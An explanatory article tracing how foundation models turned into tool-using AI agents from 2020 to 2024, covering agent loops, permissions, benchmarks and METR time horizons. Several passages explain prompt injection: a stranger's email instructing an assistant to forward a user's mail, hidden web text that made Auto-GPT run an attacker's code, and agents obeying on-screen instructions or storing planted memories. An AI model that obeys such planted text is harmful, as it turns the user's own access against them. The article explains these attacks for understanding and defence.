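# Foundation models, AI agents and security: how agents' abilities grew from 2020 to 2024, and whether risk grows with competence

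## What a foundation model is and how it becomes an agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a model chooses actions, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, reads the results and continues towards a goal that a person has set. Most current agents run on a foundation model, which a developer trains once on very broad data and other people then adapt or instruct for many different tasks. Between 2020 and 2024, these models turned agents from single-purpose systems into general ones, which now order groceries, file expense claims and write and run code. Their spread has started a debate about security, because an agent that handles more and longer tasks may make fewer mistakes but may also do more damage when it makes one or when somebody misuses it.

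### One model, many tasks

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by more than a hundred people around Stanford University. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the same methods work on images, speech and protein sequences. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that the model is unfinished, whereas "foundation" implies that others will build on it.

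The first stage of making a foundation model is pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and trains the model to predict a missing word or the next word. This needs no human labelling because the original text supplies the right answer. One example from Bommasani and colleagues is a sentence about liking some kind of sprouts, with the kind left blank. A training program compares the model's prediction with the original word, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to make that word slightly more probable, and moves on to the next gap. To fill such gaps well across millions of documents, a model has to learn grammar, many facts, the conventions of programming languages and even the usual structure of a letter of complaint. Because raw text needs no paid annotators, the developer can use far more of it than any labelled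 collection would hold.

The two common ways to put the model to work are then fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as good replies to customers' questions, and so changes the parameters. Prompting doesn't change the parameters. The user describes the task in ordinary language, perhaps with an example or two, and the model produces text that fits. Bommasani and colleagues call this in-context learning and point out that nobody had specifically trained for it or expected it; it appeared when models became large enough. In-context learning also explains most of the model's versatility. Translation, summarising, programming and planning an errand can all be done by reading and writing text, and pretraining has included some of each, so a new use often requires only a new prompt.

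Generative AI refers to models that produce text, code, images or other content. The term overlaps with "foundation model" but doesn't mean the same thing. Bommasani's group counts BERT as a foundation model, for example, but BERT learned by filling gaps in sentences, and Google used it as one of the signals behind its search results rather than to write text. Generated content matters for agents because some of it can be a command. A model can write a short text request to a calendar program, and the program will carry it out.

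When developers build many products on one base model, an improvement to the model reaches all of them, and so does a defect. One firm's inbox assistant and another's coding tool may have the same weakness, although neither firm introduced it and neither can remove it from the base model. Bommasani and colleagues warned of "single points of failure", and they thought the danger worse because a foundation model's abilities emerge from training and no engineer designs them one by one, which makes its flaws hard to list in advance. They also noted, though people who cite the warning tend to omit this, that developers who adapt a model add rules and filters, and that a flawed model can be tolerable inside a system with precautions. Products inherit the model's flaws, but whether harm follows depends on the rest of the system, and an agent has many parts besides the model.

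### The agent loop

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown University workshop report, proposes treating agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its goals are more complex, when it can work in messier surroundings, when it makes and revises its own plans, and when it acts directly instead of advising a person. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a plainer definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An agent must have at least one generative model, plus software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them.

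A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. The harness, or scaffolding, is the software that makes it an agent by running a loop. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the software and settings through which a model gets its context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps track of its work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

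The loop begins when the user types a goal. The harness puts the goal into a prompt with standing instructions and a description of each available tool, then sends the prompt to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

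In Codex, every new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one, because the model's only information about the task so far is what the prompt contains. Tool results are added to the same prompt as the user's instructions, so the prompt grows as the agent works. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt may outgrow the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. The harness then replaces the record of the task so far with a shorter one.

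Writers define "harness" differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses the word for the instructions and guardrails, and lists the tools and the environment (where the agent runs, including the files and websites it can reach) as separate parts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) also counts the loop, the tools and the management of context as harness, which is closer to Bolin's usage. It notes that engineers design harnesses around what a model cannot yet do by itself, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve, so engineers must also decide what to remove. A more competent model may well come with a different harness, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused a change in behaviour.

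The last component is permissions, which determine what data an agent may read, which systems it may change and which parties it may contact. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Ordinary software can enforce these settings whatever the model outputs. However, an agent's permissions are seldom all set in one place. The sandbox Bolin describes, a restricted area that limits what commands can reach, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

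### An assistant that books a meeting

Suppose Dana, who runs a small printing firm, tells an assistant to find Omar's email about the paper contract and book half an hour with him next week. Toner and colleagues list this kind of errand among the common tasks for a simple personal assistant.

| Stage | What happens | What enters or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Dana types the request; the harness adds standing instructions and tool descriptions | Dana's own words enter |
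| Model output, tool call | The model returns a request to search the inbox for "Omar"; the harness runs it | Nothing leaves Dana's account |
| Result | The mail service returns four messages; the harness appends their text to the prompt | **Outside text enters**: other people wrote it |
| Next output, result | The model requests next week's calendar; the harness appends the entries | More text enters, some of it from other people's invitations |
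| Next output | The model requests an invitation to Omar for Tuesday at ten; the harness checks the permissions and, if they require it, asks Dana | **An action leaves**: Omar receives the invitation |
| End | The calendar service confirms; the model writes a message to Dana and the loop stops | Dana gets a report |

The assistant is useful because it reads outside text and takes actions. Strangers can reach the model only through that text, and if the assistant couldn't act, the worst outcome would be a wrong answer on Dana's screen. These same abilities make three different kinds of harm possible.

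Failure is harm that nobody intends. Dana's inbox has emails from two people named Omar, and the assistant invites the wrong one and attaches the draft contract. Or it reads "next week" in a month-old email as if the email were new. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety document for an agent that works in a web browser, describes mistakes ranging from a typo in a sent email to a large payment to the wrong party. The slip behind the payment may be no bigger than the one behind the typo, but it leads to a more harmful action.

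Hijacking needs an adversary. One of the four messages comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward Dana's recent mail to an address the stranger controls. Planting instructions like this is called prompt injection, and if the agent obeys them, the stranger has hijacked it. Security writers call this form indirect because the attacker never interacts with the assistant and only leaves text where the assistant will find it. In a direct injection, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains, the user types in the malicious text. The stranger has no password to Dana's account but can use the access the assistant already has.

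In malicious use, the user intends the harm. For example, Dana tells the assistant to look up her customers, write to them posing as their bank, and book calls in which she will talk them into paying a false invoice. The agent is doing what its owner asked, without any mistake or intruder. OpenAI's rules for Operator forbid impersonation and deception that cause financial loss, and the company trained the model to refuse certain harmful tasks. But searches, drafts and invitations look much the same in a fraud as in honest work, so a monitor that checks tool calls one by one may not detect the fraud.

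The distinction matters because a safeguard against one of these can be useless against another. If the harness asks Dana to confirm before anything is sent, she may notice the wrong Omar or the strange forwarding address. If Dana is the fraudster, she will click "yes". OpenAI sorts the cases by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned", although the same document also calls prompt injection a category of model mistake. Calling it a mistake is partly right, since the attack works only if the model follows text it should have ignored. But unlike a mix-up over two names, prompt injection involves an attacker who studies the victim and tries again with better wording. NIST likewise separates attacks through hostile data from harm by models that nobody has tampered with, and it leaves the use of agents for cyberattacks out of its inquiry.

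### Why an email can act as an instruction

Older software had a similar weakness that programmers have largely fixed. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. When a program pasted a visitor's entry straight into a command, the visitor could type in a command of their own. The solution was to send the command and the entry separately, so that the database engine cannot run the entry, whatever it contains.

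A language model has no such separation. Dana's request, the standing instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, coded as numbers), and it computes a likely next token from all of them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the Centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers do label the parts. In the prompts that Bolin describes, each item has a role, and the system's and developer's words are supposed to outweigh the user's. But the labels are also input, and training makes the model likely to respect them without enforcing them the way a database enforces a rule.

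Training the model to disregard every request in an email wouldn't help either. Omar may have written "Tuesday is best, and please invite my colleague too", and Dana wants the assistant to take that into account. His request and the stranger's both come from outsiders and have the same grammatical form, so the assistant can only tell them apart by considering who is asking and whether Dana would agree.

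In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security specialist Bruce Schneier compares this to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate the switches. Engineers fixed that in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. NIST also regards hijacking as a new form of an old problem. David C, however, suspects that no complete fix will come for language models. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own on their behalf.

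His argument is about the model, so defences outside it are still possible. A harness is ordinary software and can refuse to forward mail to an unknown address, however persuasive the email was. His argument also doesn't imply that most injections succeed. Training and clear marking of outside text lower the odds, by amounts that testers have measured, but a designer cannot count on the odds reaching zero.

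### Competence and the three dangers

Competence means how reliably an agent completes tasks, and how long and varied those tasks can be. A more competent assistant should confuse the two Omars less often, but Dana may then trust it with the firm's accounts as well, where a rare mix-up would do more harm. It might recognize the stranger's email as a trick, or it might carry out the stranger's instructions more thoroughly than a less competent assistant could. If Dana is dishonest, the risk depends largely on whether the developer has made the assistant better at refusing dishonest requests as well as better at clerical work.

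Anthropic expects both misread intentions and prompt injection to become more serious "as agents become more capable and as businesses trust them with more consequential actions". Capability and trust can change independently, since a firm can install a stronger model without giving it new access, or give a weak model access to everything. NIST has asked developers and security researchers how the risks vary with the model's capability, with the software around it and with the tools it uses. Assessing each danger therefore means finding out whether greater competence raises or lowers it, and how much of the change comes from the competence itself and how much from the permissions that people grant because of it.

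## How pretrained models widened what agents could do, 2020 to 2024

Before 2020, the best-known AI agents played games. Developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a higher numerical reward. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind used the method on 49 Atari games, giving the program only the screen's pixels and the score. The same neural network design worked for all the games, but they had to train a separate network from scratch for each one. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions in 2019 after ten months of training. It could play only Dota 2, and with only 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters.

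Skills of this sort transferred poorly to even slightly different settings. Kansky, Silver and colleagues, in *Schema Networks* (2017), took an agent that played Breakout well, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and moved the paddle slightly up the screen. A person would hardly notice the change, but the agent's score collapsed because it had learned which button to press for each arrangement of pixels, and the arrangements were now different. People also couldn't simply tell such an agent what to do, because its goal was a reward rule that a programmer had written. To train an assistant to book meetings for Dana, the printer, a developer would have had to build a simulated inbox and calendar, write a rule that scored every outcome and let the program get an enormous number of invitations wrong. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues tried something close to this in *World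 of Bits* (2017), with about a hundred miniature web tasks such as ticking a box or picking a date. Their agents managed some of the simplest tasks but did much worse than people on many others.

The same narrowness made these agents fairly safe to run. A program confined to a simulator doesn't read strangers' email or hold passwords. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) rate the security risk of traditional AI as low because it had fixed goals, passive outputs and almost no resources of its own. The additions of the next five years removed those limits one at a time.

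### Examples in the prompt, then a browser

OpenAI's GPT-3 removed the need to train a new agent for every task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model worked examples in its prompt, usually between ten and a hundred, without changing its 175 billion parameters. It got 77% of two-digit addition problems right with no examples and all of them with fifty. A developer could now describe an agent's task in a paragraph, change the paragraph and try again within a minute.

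The same ability to learn a task from the prompt also made models vulnerable, because anyone who could add text to the prompt could teach the model a different task. This hardly mattered while the user wrote the whole prompt, but it became a problem when developers began including other people's text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the first direct prompt injections to 2022. In September of that year, Twitter users took over a remote-work website's GPT-3 bot by tweeting new instructions at it. The bot could only post replies, so the harm to its owner was limited to embarrassment.

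*WebGPT* (2021), by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, gave a model a text-only web browser. The model received a question and the text of the current page, and it replied with a command to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. It learned the commands from about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser. The researchers then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They had WebGPT produce 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

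An agent that looks things up can answer questions about events after its training, but it has to read pages written by strangers. Nakano's group thought more about the harm the agent could do to the web than about the harm those pages could do to the agent. They observed that a model with access to online forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a source, and that reinforcement learning would encourage this if the model ever happened to try it. They judged the danger very low because their browser could send searches and follow existing links but could not submit a form. In the terms of the later debate, they relied on limiting the agent's permissions, before anyone had built an agent competent enough to need such limits.

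### Reasoning, obedience and plans in words

Two changes in 2022 made language models far more useful as the core of an agent, though neither involved a tool. The first was described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google included written working in the prompt's examples, and the model then wrote out its own working before answering. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school arithmetic problems from 18% to 57%, though the method helped only very large models. It helps because the model computes each word from all the text so far, including its own, so it can build on intermediate results instead of having to reach the answer in one step. This made tasks of many steps possible for agents, but it also meant that an early mistake, or a sentence that a stranger had planted, could become a premise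 for everything that followed.

The other change was training models to follow instructions. A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had people write good responses and rank the model's attempts, then used reinforcement learning to make responses like the highly ranked ones more likely. People preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang's group wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually did what the user asked, even when it could cause harm. The training also rewarded models for following instructions without teaching them to consider who had written them, a problem that became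 clear only once models read text from outside sources.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google presented SayCan, which used a language model to help a robot choose its actions. The wheeled robot worked in an office kitchen and had a fixed list of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". When somebody told it about a spilled drink, the language model scored how well each skill's description fitted as the next step of a plan. A separate component, trained by reinforcement learning, scored how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores, then chose its next skill the same way. Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the plan was right 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time.

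Robots could thus use common-sense knowledge from text in the physical world, where a wrong step can break a glass. Ahn's group limited the damage by restricting the robot to the actions on its list. But the list also made the robot less useful, and most later agents had no such list and could take open-ended actions.

ReAct is the closest ancestor of today's agent loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in *ReAct* (2022), prompted a model to alternate between a line of reasoning and an action, with the result of each action added to the prompt. One of their questions asks which other device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was first designed for. Condensed, the run goes like this:

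| Reasoning the model writes | Action | Result added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which program the remote was made for | Search "Apple Remote" | It was designed to control Front Row, a media program |
| Find out what else controls Front Row | Search "Front Row" | No such page; a list of similar titles |
| One of those titles is the software | Search "Front Row (software)" | The remote or the keyboard's function keys control it |
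| The answer is the keyboard's function keys | Finish | – |

The third line matters most for agents because it put the failed search into the prompt, where the next line of reasoning could take it into account. In a text-based simulation of household chores, ReAct completed 71% of tasks with one or two examples in the prompt, compared with 37% for an earlier agent that had learned from thousands of expert demonstrations. On the Wikipedia questions, it scored slightly worse than plain step-by-step reasoning but made up far fewer facts. It often failed to recover from an unhelpful search result. Reasoning from what it reads grounds an agent better than working from memory, but it also gives more influence to whoever controls what the agent reads.

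### Tools, stored skills and memory

ReAct's prompt had to show the model how to use each tool. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta made tool use part of the model's training. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls and checked whether the results made the next words easier to predict. They kept a call as a training example only if its result helped, as when a calculator's output made the end of a sentence about percentages easier to predict. The resulting model, with under 7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several sets of arithmetic word problems because it used a calculator for the arithmetic.

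Toolformer's five tools could only look things up or compute, but a model that can write a request to a calculator can write one to a payment service in the same way. The payment service also requires proof of the account holder's permission, such as a password or digital key. The harness usually holds these credentials and attaches them to the call, so a hijacked agent can use them without revealing them. Su and colleagues contrast a language model on its own, which controls nothing beyond its computation, with agents that may control computing power, data, money and connections to other software. Their comparison covers what could go wrong but gives no figures on how often it does.

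Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, could write its own tools. It used GPT-4 to propose a goal suited to the player's situation, write a program to achieve it, and revise the program using the game's error messages. Voyager saved each working program in a library with a short description and retrieved it when a later task looked similar. It collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents built on language models. GPT-4's parameters never changed during the game, so everything Voyager learned was stored in the library.

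*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) stored experiences instead of programs. It put 25 characters in a simulated town and kept a plain-language diary for each. Before a character acted, the software retrieved the diary entries that were most recent, important and relevant to the moment. From time to time, the model also drew general conclusions from the entries and added them to the diary. The researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, word spread from character to character, and five of the twelve she had invited turned up.

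Code execution and lasting memory each made attacks and errors more serious. Someone who tricks an agent that runs code may gain control of a computer. A malicious email affects only one task if the agent has no lasting memory, but an agent with memory may store the email's claim and retrieve it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. Park's group foresaw "memory hacking", in which a carefully built conversation convinces a character of an event that never took place. Su and colleagues point out that a model's own invented facts can also enter its memory and shape later reasoning, so false memories can arise without an attacker.

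### Auto-GPT: every tool, little reliability

By the spring of 2023, an enthusiast could assemble all of this from existing parts. In March, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a name for the agent and some goals, such as researching a market and building up a business. The program then searched the web, wrote and ran code, saved files and stored notes until it marked the goals complete. Auto-GPT became one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

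Users soon found that Auto-GPT seldom finished anything. It repeated searches, split tasks into smaller tasks without doing them, and drifted from its assigned goal. Han Xiao, head of the software company Jina AI, calculated in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023) that a small job of fifty steps would cost $14.40 in OpenAI fees, whether or not it produced anything useful.

*GAIA* (2023) made a controlled comparison of people and GPT-4 on 466 questions, which Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues designed to be simple for people but laborious for machines. Questions on the second level of difficulty take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. People answered 92% of these, while GPT-4 answered 2.6% without tools and 9.7% when people picked suitable tools for it by hand. Auto-GPT, which ran on GPT-4 and had the web and a code interpreter, answered 0.4%. So the tools were useful, but the model couldn't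 yet choose and combine them reliably over many steps, and it did slightly worse when it chose its own tools than it did with no tools.

Arithmetic explains much of this. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a task of twenty steps only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Small gains in reliability thus produce large gains in the length of task an agent can complete, and so does the ability to notice a mistake and try something else. GPT-4 was bad at noticing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read through 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of the model and found that in 12 of them it had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Among 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, they found only 2 such cases. (The o1 runs more often ended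 because the model gave up too soon.)

Auto-GPT could hardly complete a market survey, but that didn't make it safe. In June 2023 the security firm Positive Security showed that an attacker could hijack it through a web page. When a user asked Auto-GPT to summarize the page, hidden text in the page led it to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Auto-GPT was competent enough for this because the attacker had already done the planning and needed only a few steps from it.

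### Screen, mouse and keyboard

Until 2024, most agents reached other software through connections that a programmer had built for them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that could operate a computer as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as clicking, typing or moving the pointer to a position it specifies by counting pixels. The harness then sends a new screenshot showing the result. Since nearly all office software has a screen interface, this gave agents access to thousands of programs for which nobody had written a connection.

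Claude was clumsy at using a computer at first. While Anthropic's staff were filming demonstrations, it clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it left a coding task and opened photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Screen control also removed a useful restriction. A calendar connection lets an agent do only what calendar software permits, but an agent that controls the screen can use every account the user is logged in to, from the bank to the staff records, unless somebody gives it a separate machine with separate accounts. It also reads anything visible, including advertisements, pop-up windows and words inside images. Anthropic warned at the launch that Claude would sometimes follow instructions it found on the screen even when they conflicted with the user's.

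Programming agents gained similar reach in a different way. Zhang and colleagues note that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products work inside a company's code and command line, so the security questions are which files they can open, what they can run and whether they find "secrets", the passwords and keys that programmers leave in files. In their account, the danger shifted over the whole period from harmful output to harmful action, which may happen before a human reviewer steps in.

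### Three tests and their scores

Researchers needed tests that matched these abilities, and three became standard. In all three, a program checks whether the agent achieved the result, regardless of how convincing its final message sounds.

*WebArena* (2023), by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, tests agents on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages, with a map and reference works to consult. An agent might have to plan a driving route between museums and save it to a file on the code-hosting site, which a checker then inspects. For *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected reports of real bugs and missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code as it stood at the time, and the project's own tests check whether the agent's change solves the problem without breaking anything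 else. *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, sets tasks on a real desktop operating system, such as correcting a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and then checks the machine's state.

| Test | Tasks | Human success | Best agent at publication | Best agent by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 78.2% | 14.4% | 57.1% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | None measured; people had fixed every case | 2.0% | 71.7%, on a cleaned subset of 500 tasks |
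| OSWorld | 369 | 72.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |

The WebArena and OSWorld figures for the end of 2024 are the previous records that OpenAI listed when it launched its own browser agent in January 2025. The 71.7% on SWE-bench, which Zhang and colleagues cite, belongs to o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released the following April. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 2% because it comes from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers created in August 2024 by removing unclear and unfairly graded tasks. Even so, agents had clearly advanced fastest in programming and lagged far behind in work done through a screen. The high WebArena figure also came from specialised browsing agents, while the best agent that relied on a general screen interface had reached only 36.2%.

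Scores like these measure the model together with its harness, the software around it. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands for searching and editing code, with concise feedback after each. The model solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, up from 1.3% when it worked from a one-off selection of files. A single sentence in the prompt can also change a score. When Zhou's group told GPT-4 that it could declare a WebArena task impossible, it gave up on more than half of the tasks that were possible. Deleting that sentence raised its score from 11.7% to 14.4%. Some of the progress between 2023 and 2024 therefore came from better harnesses, and testing a model in one harness may understate what it can do in another.

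### How long a task can an agent finish?

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared, and a benchmark stops being informative when scores near the top. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50% time horizon, which avoids both problems. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human to complete, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

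Computing it takes three steps. Kwa's team first assembled 170 tasks, from questions that take a person a few seconds (which of these files is a shell script?) to projects of many hours, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then had skilled professionals attempt most of them, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours altogether, and based each task's length on the successful attempts. Finally, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

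p = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes people, *p* is the agent's chance of completing it, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to the agent's record gives β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing the task.

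METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours at the time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

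Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Growth seems to have sped up in the later years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR cautions that the choice of tasks affects the trend, since the new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. By March 2026 even the larger set was close to being too easy to measure the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but advised against taking the number literally because its interval was so wide. Even so, in January she had expected the field to take until the end of the year to get much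 beyond that estimate.

METR published its latest revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the main result is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles every 3.6 months.

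| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
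| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – | Faisal |

The rate of growth in METR's time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could plausibly more than double or halve them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set and had estimated the rest.

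Equal multiples in time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models covered much of that easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the apparent surge of 2024 may therefore come from the measuring scale, though this cannot explain the increase from one hour to several days.

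The 50% in the definition matters more for risk than any of this, because nobody would trust a firm's accounts to an assistant that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues also computed the horizon at 80% reliability and found it four to six times shorter, with nearly the same doubling time. The formula also allows a rough guess at the 99% horizon. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86 and the 99% horizon is roughly 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% figure because it has too few tasks to check the curve that far out, but it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar pace.

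### From tidy tasks to paid work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and gradable by a program, which real work seldom is. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The human times also came from people who were new to each task. On a sample of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. A one-week horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer can do in a week than to what an experienced employee can. Horizons also vary between fields. In 2025, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on looking at a screen than for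 software tasks.

The November revision included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design a new evaluation that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Still, Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model of a year earlier had been clearly below it. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason that models lag on tasks like these. It has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and supply the reward, but it is much harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

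Some critics conclude that the horizon misleads. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. He found that, at 80% success, forecasts built on METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. His criticism is partly of the forecasts, which estimate horizons from other benchmark scores, as well as of METR's measurements. The results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggest that the horizon overstates what models can do at work. Hong tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

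*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, including files that wouldn't open, videos that stopped far too early and drawings that showed the same house differently from one view to the next.

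Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. At that rate, an agent matches the freelancer on about two projects in five. It works from a folder of files, with no access to the client's email, bank account or customers.

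## How foundation models shortened the path to deployment

Deployment is the work of turning a model into something people use with real data, including connecting an agent to a client's email or bank account. Foundation models made much of this work quicker, as the history of a simple booking assistant shows.

### A booking assistant in 2019 and in 2024

In 2019, a developer building an assistant for Dana would usually have begun by listing the requests it had to recognise, such as making, moving or cancelling a booking. Each type of request needed sample sentences with the names, dates and times labelled by hand. A small model trained on these could sort Dana's requests and pick out the details, but a programmer still had to write the conversation as a set of rules. Google's Duplex system, announced in 2018, phoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings, but even Google had to train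 it for each kind of booking.

| Step | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | List every type of request | Describe the job in a paragraph |
| Gather data | Write and label sample sentences | Put a few examples in the prompt, or none |
| Train | Train a model to recognise requests | Call a provider's model over the internet |
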